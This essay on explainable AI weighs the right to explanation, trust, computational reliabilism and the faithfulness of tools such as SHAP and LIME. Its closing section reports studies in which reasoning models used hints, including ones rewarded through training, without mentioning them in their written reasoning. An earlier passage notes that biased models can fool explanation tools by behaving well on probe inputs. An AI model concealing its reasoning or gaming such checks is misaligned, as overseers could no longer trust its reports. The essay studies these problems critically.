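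Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that evidence of unfairness would serve people just as well as an explanation. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs that he was qualified for. All the applications involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint. As Vredenburgh points out, most rejected applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. If an employer tells someone that her credit score counted against her, she probably won't know that the employer treats it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. To object, she needs to know why the employer thinks it is relevant.

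Vredenburgh mainly wants an explanation of the rule an algorithm follows, rather than of a single output. The Australian government used an algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. This produced false debts for seasonal workers, who had earned most of their money in a few months. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could contest their debts without a detailed explanation of their own cases.

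That example suits her argument unusually well, because the method was simple arithmetic and anyone could see the mistake. A simple rule that describes a neural network may be only roughly true, and Vredenburgh recognizes that it could give people an illusion of understanding. She would give them free help from experts. She would rule out any system that imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to comply with its rules.

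Cordasco and Véliz (2026) think self-advocacy can't support a general right to an explanation. To serve self-advocacy, an explanation must be true to how the decision was made, and others must be able to check it. They argue that meeting these conditions makes open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker must work out the right criteria along the way, less accurate, whether a person or a machine makes them. They still think decision-makers sometimes owe a full explanation on grounds of legality, fairness or trust, so their objection doesn't refute Kim and Routledge's argument.

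A simpler argument is based on prediction. In *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay reprinted in Scientific American, Bailey says that we trust people whose behavior we can anticipate and who act as they should. Bailey argues that we can't trust an opaque system because we can't predict its behavior. Bailey's example is a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and endanger its passengers. A human driver could at least explain the choice afterwards.

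But explaining behavior and predicting it are different abilities. A driver who swerves may be able to explain why afterward, without having known a second earlier that he would do it. And people can learn from a million trips that a car stops at red lights, even if they don't understand its software. Bailey's argument is stronger after an unexpected failure, because people's predictions have just turned out to be wrong and they need a new basis for making them. Either an explanation or better tests might provide one.

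### Arguments against a right to explanation

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that AI systems can supply the explanations people want from them. In her view, explaining a decision involves identifying "difference makers", factors without which it would have gone the other way, in as much detail as the person asking needs. Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage because she has a short loan history. Knowing this may be enough if she only wants to do better next time. To judge whether the bank is fair, she also has to learn why loan history counts, since a long one might be a sign of responsible borrowing or only of wealth.

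Taylor argues that asking software for a reason is a mistake, because software doesn't have reasons. Taylor adds that in complex models it may be impossible to find even the factors that made a difference to a decision, and that a right to explanation would require companies to be far more open than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If lending software consistently favors the rich, that is enough reason to act, however the software works.

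The natural reply is that the bank has reasons even if its software has none. Somebody decided to use the model, and the bank can say why it lets loan history count. Taylor anticipates this and answers that companies usually keep such reasons secret. But a right to explanation is supposed to end that secrecy, and Taylor agrees that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons once it became more open. Her point about missing difference makers is harder to answer, and it depends on the factual question of how well tools can find them.

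Judging by outcomes also ignores whether people are given adequate reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving such reasons is part of respecting people as agents. Telling a woman that a bank's refusals are fair on average doesn't explain why it refused her.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases no such right exists. Depending on the version of the right, they find it superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than another way of securing the same good. They also see no justification for demanding more from automated decisions than from comparable policies based on social or natural science. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think these cases are "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty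 as a right.

Their complaint about double standards doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, whose right to explanation covers any opaque bureaucracy, with or without computers. The point about rarity is a good argument against a right to have every automated decision explained. Some decisions hardly need an explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light. A short description of what he did is enough to justify the ticket.

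The objection that such cases are rare carries less weight against a right that people can use only after something has gone wrong. Few convicted people are innocent, but that is no reason to abolish appeals. When a failure is unexpected, the other safeguards have also already been tried, and the tests and audits did not catch the problem.

### Whether trust means not asking questions

There is some reason to doubt the assumption, shared by all these arguments, that explanation and trust go together. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust that people can have in objects as well as in each other. A climber who trusts her rope relies on it without wondering whether it will hold. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes also relies on the ground, but he doesn't trust it, because he examines it before each step. Nguyen thinks objects can even betray us, roughly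 as a failing memory can, because we had made them part of how we think and act. If trust is unquestioning in this way, a person who keeps asking for explanations of an AI's behavior doesn't trust it.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, argue that explanation fosters trust only if it helps to justify a belief that the system is trustworthy, and if that belief leads people to monitor the system less. They doubt that explanation does this for a doctor who uses a diagnostic program, because studying an explanation is itself a kind of monitoring, and the program's test results are better evidence of its reliability.

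A patient is in a different position, because she has to trust the doctor and the program together. Suppose a dermatologist and a program disagree about a skin lesion, and a tool highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the program. If those parts are nowhere near the lesion, the dermatologist has good reason to prefer his own judgment. The patient can ask fewer questions herself because her doctor is checking the program.

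Narayanan and Tan (2023), in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, argue that organizations cannot get staff both to trust an AI tool and to make good use of its explanations, because explanations help only people who examine them critically, and trusting a tool means setting aside questions about it. They call the result an "implementation gap". They suggest rethinking what trust and explanation involve, or having some people trust the tool and others question it.

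The conflict between trusting and questioning is much less serious if they happen at different times. Nguyen allows that people can question their trust and can come to trust through deliberation. A climber whose rope slips will inspect it before she climbs again, and if she finds nothing wrong she may soon stop thinking about it. Narayanan and Tan grant that after a harmful malfunction explanations can help to trace what happened and prevent a repeat, even if users had long since stopped reading them. A failure is therefore a good time to ask questions, and Kim and Routledge's remedial right takes effect then.

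Their updating right fits this argument less well because it also covers people for whom nothing has gone wrong. But the company's readiness to explain is supposed to reassure customers, and it can do that without their constantly asking for explanations. Similarly, shoppers feel more comfortable in a store that accepts returns, even though most never return anything.

A remaining problem is that people can't ask for an explanation of a failure they haven't noticed. A passenger notices when a taxi brakes hard on an empty road, but a credit limit that is too low looks like any other. The more people trust a system, the less likely they are to catch such errors, so somebody who doesn't trust it, perhaps an auditor or a regulator, has to look for them. This supports Narayanan and Tan's idea of dividing the work.

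### Trust in the company and trust in the system

Kim and Routledge's argument is mainly about whether customers can trust a company, not whether they should rely on its software. A company could honestly explain every failure of a product that keeps failing. Nguyen makes a similar point about climbers deciding whether to trust an old rope. They want to know what has happened to that rope, not whether its manufacturer had good intentions.

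The two kinds of trust would be harder to separate if nobody could answer for a system without understanding it. The philosopher Koskinen argues that people can't take appropriate responsibility for how opaque AI systems in science work, and that there is therefore nobody to trust. Peters disagrees, and everyday cases seem to support Peters, at least on liability. A woman can apologize for her dog's bite and pay the medical bill without knowing why the dog bit. But her neighbors may reasonably want the dog on a leash until she finds out.

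The argument therefore gives some support to the claim that explanation becomes necessary after an unexpected failure, provided that the explanation covers what the company did and what it will now change. Someone must also explain the software's output, but only if people need that explanation to correct the fault or to know that they have corrected it.

The argument doesn't support the claim that explanation is sufficient. Kim and Routledge concede that a right to explanation can't fix companies whose business depends on surveillance and manipulation. They hope only that customers who learn how a company has treated them will be better able to adjust their trust in it, and some of those customers will have good reason to trust it less.

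## Whether proven reliability can take the place of explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They had good reason to, because they could see that it worked. If a drug can deserve trust on its record alone, perhaps an opaque AI system can too, in which case trust does not always require explanation.

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that proven reliability can take the place of explanation in medicine. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work, and they explain their own decisions imperfectly, so he sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. He also thinks insisting on explanations can hurt patients. Suppose an opaque program finds 95 of every 100 cancers and an explainable one finds 90. A hospital that chooses the explainable program will miss five more cancers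 in every 100, and the explanations will do little to help those patients.

London's argument assumes a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which may be smaller than people think. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear inverse relationship between the two. If an explainable program is just as accurate, the argument gives a hospital no reason to prefer the opaque one. A record of reliability is also easier to build for aspirin than for software, because aspirin is the same molecule that doctors prescribed in 1920, while a company can change a program overnight and a hospital can buy a new scanner that produces slightly different images.

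Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people can usually get what they want from explanations in other ways. A reliable process already justifies believing a system's outputs. People can detect discrimination by comparing results across groups, and developers can correct many biases without understanding the model. To reconcile a program's output with their own conflicting judgment, Krishnan suggests, doctors need to know only which features the program considered. Buijsman doubts this, because lists of influential features have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments.

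Krishnan's answer on discrimination works only if someone thinks to compare the right groups. The Australian welfare algorithm described earlier produced false debts for seasonal workers, and an auditor who compared only men with women might well have missed this.

### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is the most developed account of what makes an opaque system reliable. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies it to medicine. The account adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her, even if she knows nothing about retinas. Similarly, if a program called "dose-AI" reliably recommends the right dose of chemotherapy, a doctor is justified in trusting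 its recommendation. Durán and Jongsma say their theory is unusual in that it "makes no attempts to solve" opacity.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls an algorithm reliable if its outputs are true most of the time, where "true" means good enough for the purpose at hand. He has in mind a tendency rather than just a track record, so the algorithm must also be disposed to do well in suitable cases that have not come up yet. Since nobody can observe a tendency directly, people have to infer it from "reliability indicators", which he sorts into three types:

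- **Technical performance** includes accuracy and error rates, but also how developers collected the data, checked results against real cases and handled errors.
- **Scientific practice** concerns whether the algorithm makes use of established knowledge about its subject, and whether people with the right expertise helped to build it.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers debate, testing and replication by the communities that have to accept or reject the results.

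No single indicator of reliability is decisive, and how much each one matters depends on the context. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, had inadequately tested software, cryptic error messages and no independent safety mechanism to stop the beam. A reliabilist could have judged it unreliable on those grounds without tracing the bug. A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. Durán reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology succeeded in the American market, but that only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark came close to local doctors' best diagnoses.

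Durán's main example of an unreliable system is a neural network that supposedly recognized criminals by their faces. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954, which is the probability that it will rank a randomly chosen "criminal" above a randomly chosen "non-criminal". Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, which is not quite the same. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. They took this as evidence that it had not just memorized the photos, and announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

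Wu and Zhang's network does well on some technical indicators but fails the others. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws, courts and social conditions, so legalizing cannabis can change who counts as a criminal without changing anyone's face. Wu and Zhang used no criminology or psychology and did not work with psychologists or legal experts, an approach Durán calls "just a bunch of data analysis".

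Durán thinks the case counts against transparency too, because Wu and Zhang would be arguing in a circle if they justified the network's outputs by pointing to the functions that produced them. But they pointed to a test score, which is evidence of reliability, not an explanation. If a tool had shown that the network was responding to smiles or shirt collars, it could have exposed the problem faster than a debate about criminology. He admits in a footnote that a defender of explanation tools could make a similar argument.

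The scientific indicators also bring back some of the need for explanation that the theory was supposed to avoid. Asking whether faces have any known connection with crime is asking for an explanation of why the method should work at all, though not of a single output. Aspirin would have failed this test for 70 years, while its mechanism was unknown. Durán makes an exception for such cases and lets experts accept unexplained results after testing them independently, for instance in clinical trials.

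This exception covers aspirin, but it might also cover the face classifier if its predictions held up on thousands of new faces. Most people would still object to the police using it, because treating a man as a criminal on account of his face is unjust however reliable the classifier is. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point to this gap in Durán and Jongsma's argument between epistemic justification, which concerns what to believe, and normative justification, which concerns what to do. Other commentators worried that reliability might be necessary for trust but not sufficient, as Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers*.

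### Who uses the system, and for what

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think it leaves out the user. Their example is KIARA, a project to build a robot for exploring dangerous places, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If the robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while a developer who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The developer therefore forms true beliefs more reliably than the novice from the same output. Similarly, the robot's radiation map was designed for solid sources, so a police officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated room that looks safe on the map. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that reliability belongs to the person and the system together.

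They also argue that the required reliability should rise with the stakes. If you remember that your bank is open on Saturdays, your memory is good enough to rely on when being wrong would mean a small fine, but you should check the hours when it would mean disaster. Similarly, a 95% success rate might be fine for recommending films but unacceptable for detecting radiation.

Most users can't assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would need a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems developers expect. This model wouldn't explain each output, but it would still give information about how the system works, so Schmidt and Blatt say reliabilism can't avoid transparency altogether.

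A model's record of accurate predictions can also mislead people about what will happen if they act on them. Durán discusses a model that accurately predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. Doctors had expected it to compare patients who received the same care, but in the data, hospitals had treated asthmatic patients differently. If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home because of the prediction, they could have lost the care that kept their risk low. Durán uses the case to show that good technical and scientific indicators are not enough. The case is also good evidence for the value of explanation, because doctors could object only once they knew how the model treated asthma.

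For some outputs, proven reliability can't replace explanation because nobody can prove that the system is reliable. *When is explainable AI useful?* (2025) distinguishes outputs that people can verify independently from those they can't, such as a judgment about which of several things is best. A biopsy can show whether a program was right about a mole. Checking whether a hiring program chose the best applicant is much harder, partly because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

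Explanations need to be reliable too. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which concerns people working with autonomous systems, points out that explanations solve nothing unless people trust both the system and its explanations. If another program generates the explanation, people need evidence that this program is accurate.

### Baron, Fan and Robertson on trust

A 2025 exchange in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* applied the same question to trust. Baron's *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) argues as follows.

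1. Some kinds of trust require explanation, but those kinds are not appropriate for AI.
2. The kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI do not require explanation.
3. So explanation is not necessary for any trust in AI that matters.

In a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron illustrated the first premise with the example of a cat sitter. If you trust her to act from goodwill or a sense of obligation, you need some understanding of why she does what she does. Like Ryan, Baron thinks current AI can't have goodwill, so people should place this kind of trust only in the developers and officials behind a system.

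The second premise concerns more moderate kinds of trust. One is the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen described in the case of the climber's rope. Another is giving a system authority to make decisions on your behalf, roughly as you might give a lawyer power of attorney. Baron argues that evidence of good performance can justify both. He imagines finding an alien device in a field that is very good at recommending recipes you like. After enough good recommendations, it would be reasonable to rely on the device, even if explaining how it works were impossible in principle. Baron agrees that an explanation would make reliance easier, but doesn't think it is required.

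Fan (2025) replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* that opacity makes AI systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, then defended Baron, whose case he considers stronger than Fan allows. As Robertson presents the dispute, Baron claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have "a sound inductive basis", and Fan denies this. They therefore disagree about the second premise, specifically whether enough past successes of the right kind can make trust appropriate when nobody knows what produced them.

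Duede (2022) partly supports Fan, arguing that past reliability alone can't justify scientists in relying on deep learning models. Past successes, like the robotaxi's 500 morning trips, are good evidence only about similar cases. People know roughly which similarities matter for a ladder, such as the weight on it and the state of the rungs, but they may not know which ones matter for an opaque network.

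Suppose the alien device recommends a mushroom stew one evening and everyone who eats it is poisoned. Baron can say that trusting the device was reasonable until then, just as it is reasonable to trust a driver who later has a first accident, but not that people should go on as before. They will certainly no longer trust it unquestioningly, and its past record is no longer a sound basis for trusting it about similar dinners. Without an explanation, they don't know whether "similar" covers only stews, anything with mushrooms, or every dinner.

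Fan can say that the poisoning was always possible and that the good dinners had hidden how little anyone knew. That seems right, but it doesn't tell people what to do if no one ever finds an explanation. An opaque medical program might still make fewer serious mistakes than doctors do, even counting the unexplained mistake. Fan's claim is about trust, so someone who accepts it could keep relying on the program without trusting it. Fan's view would then differ little in practice from Baron's, since Baron's moderate kinds of trust are close to reliance.

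Baron gives a good medical example of trust recovering without a full explanation. Companies withdrew thalidomide in the early 1960s after it caused severe birth defects. In 1998 the US regulator approved it for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it harms embryos until 2010. Regulators had restored limited trust in the drug by learning when it was dangerous, although they didn't know why. But it helped that pregnancy is a clear condition that doctors can check for. If an AI system fails because of some combination of pixels that has no name, it may be much harder to specify when the system is dangerous.

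### An accurate system and a good decision

Buijsman reads London, Krishnan and the reliabilists as holding that a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough, as a criminal trial is supposed to. He replies that even if outcomes are all that matter, we can't tell from a system's accuracy how good the outcomes will be, because a person usually makes the decision using the system's output.

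Suppose a program diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly. The doctor using it wrongly overrules eight of the correct diagnoses and catches only one of the ten errors. Together they diagnose 83 patients correctly, fewer than the program alone. In experiments, people often ignore good advice and follow bad advice. Existing explanation tools have rarely helped, but Buijsman expects good explanations to help, because they would make it easier to check whether a system has used the right features in a sensible way.

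A reliabilist can accept all this and measure the doctor and the program together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, propose exactly that. They treat the person and the AI system as one process, and count it as evidence of reliability if the pair has made smaller errors than either would alone:

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

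Here $L$ is the average error on a set of past cases. Ferrario and colleagues don't consider passing this test necessary or sufficient for reliability. If a doctor is wrong 40% of the time, a program 35% and the two together 30%, they pass the test but are still wrong far too often. If the program is perfect, the doctor and program can't pass, because they can't do better together than the program does alone. Calculating any of these figures also requires knowing the right answers, so a doctor can't use the test to decide whether to believe the output in front of her.

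Measuring the team is a good answer to Buijsman's point about misuse, but he also argues that people use reasons to correct mistakes. Someone who contests a decision may agree with every fact in her file but disagree with the reasoning, and she can't argue against reasoning that nobody can state. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have proposed letting people suggest a different decision rule and testing it against the system's own. Buijsman replies that nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's rule draws the line, so it is hard to say what the alternative would change.

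He suggests more tentatively that explanations might help engineers make targeted repairs, but he admits that this may be partly "wishful thinking", since engineers can do little to change a network except retrain it. Some methods can now locate and alter the parts of a network that cause a behavior, though the effects are not always predictable.

So reliabilists can explain how a developer might improve a system by retraining and testing it again, but they have less to offer a person who thinks the system got her own case wrong. Buijsman adds arguments that don't depend on outcomes, such as the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that power over people is legitimate in a democracy only if those who exercise it can explain it. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases would help people challenge the system as a whole, but not a single decision.

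Buijsman thinks hospitals and companies can keep using opaque AI as long as they can explain the final decision, and he describes three ways to arrange this.

- A program for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and doctors then decide on the basis of test results they understand.
- In a Swedish breast-screening study, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, and the patient went on to further tests if either of them flagged it. This arrangement detected more cancers than the usual pair of radiologists and took less work.
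- A health insurer's program pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without AI assistance and can explain any rejection.

These are sensible designs, but someone can explain a decision without revealing that an AI failure affected it. Suppose the sepsis program never suggests the one test that would have revealed the infection. The doctor could fully and honestly explain her diagnosis from the tests she did run, but her explanation would leave out the cause of the mistake. Buijsman assumes that doctors will remain good at choosing tests, but they may get worse at it the longer a program does it for them.

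Durán and Jongsma's dose-AI is a harder case because the program outputs the dose, which is what the doctor has to decide. She can explain why her patient needs the drug, but if he asks why he is getting 60 milligrams rather than 50, she can only say that the program recommended it. Buijsman would want to change the program's role, for instance by having the doctor work out the dose herself and the program warn her if its dose differed. But if the program's doses are really better than hers, patients will be worse off whenever she overrules it, which is London's complaint. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, there is no outcome-based argument against using it.

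The doctor might also tell the patient that people in a trial did better on the program's doses than on doses doctors chose. That is a reason for her decision, and people accept similar reasons for taking aspirin. If giving that reason counts as explaining the decision, Buijsman is much closer to the reliabilists than he seems. The difference between them reappears if the patient gets an overdose. The trial still explains why the doctor followed the program, but not why this dose was too high. The hospital needs to find out why, or at least which other patients are at risk, before it can safely use the program again.

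The output can't be separated from the decision in Buijsman's own opening example, a car that slowed because it mistook the moon for a traffic light. Nobody has time to make a considered decision between the car detecting a traffic light and braking for it.

### Whether people are any easier to explain

London's remark that doctors explain themselves imperfectly is part of a wider objection. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque AI hold it to a higher standard than people because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, but they may not be what led her to it. Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask AI for the same kind of justification and nothing deeper.

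The same disagreement arises over science. In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen calls scientists' reliance on opaque AI "blind". In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) answers that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely by people, because any inference from data can be wrong.

People's explanations can be useful even though people are opaque. Buijsman points out that others can assess the reasons a person gives even if she is wrong about her own motives. If a judge says she imposed a long sentence because the defendant had earlier convictions, an appeal court can check whether he had any and whether they justify the sentence. An AI system could in principle produce reasons that people could check in the same way. This would test whether the reasons support the decision, but not whether they describe how the system reached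 it.

*Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends a double standard for some situations and applies the argument to automated transport. There is a good case for a double standard after a failure on the road. If a driver falls asleep and crashes, everyone has a fair idea of what happened and how tired drivers behave, and her mistake doesn't make other drivers more dangerous. But when a car brakes for a shadow, every car with the same software may do it too, and people's experience of human error won't help them predict when that will happen.

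But software is also easier to experiment on than people are. Engineers can show a program the same image a thousand times, moving, lightening or removing a shadow, and see when it brakes. They can't return a human driver to the second before a crash to run the same test. The higher standard is therefore reasonable partly because companies can meet it, often by testing the software thoroughly even if they can't explain everything that happens inside it.

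## Whether an explanation is true of the system

Engineers can also test an explanation by experimenting on the software. For example, a company might say that a robotaxi braked suddenly because of a shadow. If the software brakes just as hard after engineers remove the shadow from the image, the explanation is false, even if it sounded sensible.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. Plausible explanations are often unfaithful, because people judge an explanation by what they know about the world, and hardly anyone knows what goes on inside a neural network. For example, it is plausible that a Tesla displayed the moon as a traffic light because the moon was low and yellow. But suppose the software had responded to a bright disc of any color against a dark sky. A driver who believed the plausible explanation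 might switch the feature off under yellow moons and leave it on under white ones, and her car would slow down again.

After a failure, people want to know which other cases are dangerous and what to change. A false explanation leads them to the wrong cases, and it can be worse than no explanation if it makes them stop looking. So only a faithful explanation can support trust after a failure. Unfaithful explanations can still be useful in other ways. For example, an appeal court can check a judge's stated reasons even if they weren't the real ones, but those reasons may not help anyone predict what sentence the judge will give next.

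No usable explanation is perfectly faithful. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite the philosopher Anders Søgaard's point that the most faithful explanation of a network would be a complete description of it, which nobody could take in. Every shorter explanation leaves something out, and the question is whether the omission matters to the person asking. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, argue that developers should check an explanation's faithfulness first, partly because they can do so without involving users. They add that developers often overlook this check.

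### Explaining a model from outside

Many explanation tools study how a model's outputs change with its inputs, without looking inside it. LIME, a popular tool, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input features by averaging how much each feature changes the output over every possible order of adding the features. Counterfactual methods look for a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as an extra $3,000 of income that would have secured a loan.

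An example shows how these methods work and how they can mislead. Suppose a car's software gives every scene a danger score and brakes if the score is above 0.4. The score is normally 0.1 and rises to 0.9 only when there is a dark patch on the road and the sun is low at the same time. One afternoon both are present, and the car brakes.

One way to measure importance is to remove each factor in turn. Without the dark patch the score falls by 0.8, and with the patch but a high sun it also falls by 0.8, so each factor gets an importance of 0.8. SHAP's method gives a different answer. If the patch comes first it adds nothing and the sun then adds 0.8, while if the sun comes first the patch adds 0.8. The average for each is

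$$\phi_{\text{patch}} = \phi_{\text{sun}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) = 0.4$$

Both calculations are correct. The first measures what would happen without a factor, and the second divides the credit among the factors. Bove and colleagues similarly expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful, because the two methods rest on different assumptions.

Problems arise when someone uses SHAP's numbers to predict what the car will do elsewhere. They would naturally take the numbers to mean that each factor adds 0.4 to the usual score of 0.1.

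| Scene | Score if each factor adds 0.4 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, high sun | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dark patch, high sun | 0.5 (brakes) | 0.1 |
| No patch, low sun | 0.5 (brakes) | 0.1 |
| Dark patch, low sun | 0.9 (brakes) | 0.9 (brakes) |

This reading exactly fits the scene that SHAP explained but is wrong about the two scenes most like it. A fleet operator who relied on it would keep cars off shaded roads at noon and off open roads in the late afternoon, though the cars are safe on both. SHAP isn't meant to predict what happens in other scenes, but after a failure people want an explanation that does.

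Counterfactuals are easier to check. Anyone with access to the software can run it on the scene without the dark patch and see that the car doesn't brake. But the car also would not have braked if the sun had been higher, and a company might prefer to give that explanation. Bove and colleagues warn that developers whose interests conflict with those of users can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable.

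In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that are understandable without a separate explanation. If a simple explanation matched an opaque model on every input, nobody would need the opaque model, so a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs. Schuster and Boge cite one of Rudin's examples, in which two nearly identical saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, were given as explanations for radically different predictions.

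Soon afterwards, other researchers showed that a developer could deliberately fool LIME and SHAP. Both tools test a model on artificial inputs. If a biased model gave unbiased results on those inputs, its explanation could show no sign of bias while the model still discriminated against real people.

Rudin's advice avoids these problems because an understandable model is its own explanation. The advice is realistic for credit scoring, where understandable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones, but much less realistic for chatbots or for recognizing objects on a road.

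For systems that remain opaque, Schuster and Boge propose two criteria that an explanation should meet.

- Explanatory robustness compares methods. Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same output, and different explanations of different outputs.
- Explanatory-method robustness concerns a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different cases.

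Take any two cases, each an input together with its output. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the cases and $D$ the distance between the method's explanations of them. In this simplified notation, a single method is robust if

$$\Delta < a \;\Rightarrow\; D < b$$

$$\Delta > A \;\Rightarrow\; D > B$$

The tolerances $a$, $b$, $A$ and $B$ depend on the context. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions to the second condition because two quite different cases sometimes have the same explanation.

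The second condition matters because a tool that highlighted the middle of every picture would be consistent but uninformative. Rudin's saliency maps fail this condition. So do most of the saliency methods in another study that Schuster and Boge discuss, because those methods produced very similar maps for trained networks and for untrained networks with random settings. An untrained network has not learned anything, so a map that looks the same for both can't be showing what the trained one learned. Other maps fail the first condition. When researchers shifted all the input data by a constant, several kinds of map changed although the network's predictions did not.

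Schuster and Boge want each method to pass on its own before anyone compares it with others, because several methods can agree and all be wrong. In the braking example, a straight-line formula fitted to all four scenes, which is roughly what LIME would produce, gives each factor an importance of 0.4, just as SHAP does. Neither result shows that the patch and the sun matter only in combination.

Schuster and Boge regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient, and they leave open how often explanations that meet them are correct. Even as a necessary condition, the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations seems a little too strict. As Bove and colleagues point out, an explanation may be unstable because the model is. If a network gave two nearly identical pictures the same label for different reasons, a faithful method would have to give different explanations, and so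 would fail the test. A network that has just failed unexpectedly may well be unstable in this way.

### The model's own account

Chatbots can also explain their own answers, but an explanation that is easy to read may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers looked inside one of the company's Claude models while it added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Because the explanation correctly describes how to add, nobody could have known from reading it that the model had used a different method.

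Reasoning models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This might be better evidence of how they reached the answer than an explanation given afterwards, and in 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it is. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint toward a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

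Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The six kinds of hint included an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's data. When training had rewarded the models for exploiting the hints, they mentioned them less than 2% of the time. That last result is the most worrying for anyone investigating a failure, since an investigator would want to catch a model that has learned to exploit a flaw in its training.

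Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. In the 10,276 runs where the model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint about 70% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when the hint supposedly came from unauthorized access to the answer key.

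These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but they depend heavily on how acknowledgment is judged. Young had an AI model decide whether the reasoning acknowledged each hint, which gave an overall rate of about 70%. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 83%. For hints that quoted a Stanford professor, the rate was 54% under the first procedure and 97% under the second. Young's hints were also more explicit than Anthropic's, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's main test against 39% in Anthropic's. The difference between the studies is therefore weak evidence of whether models are improving.

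Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is all that many users see. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87% of cases, but the final answer did in only 29%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A developer who can read the reasoning may therefore know why a model gave an answer, while a customer who sees only the answer does not.

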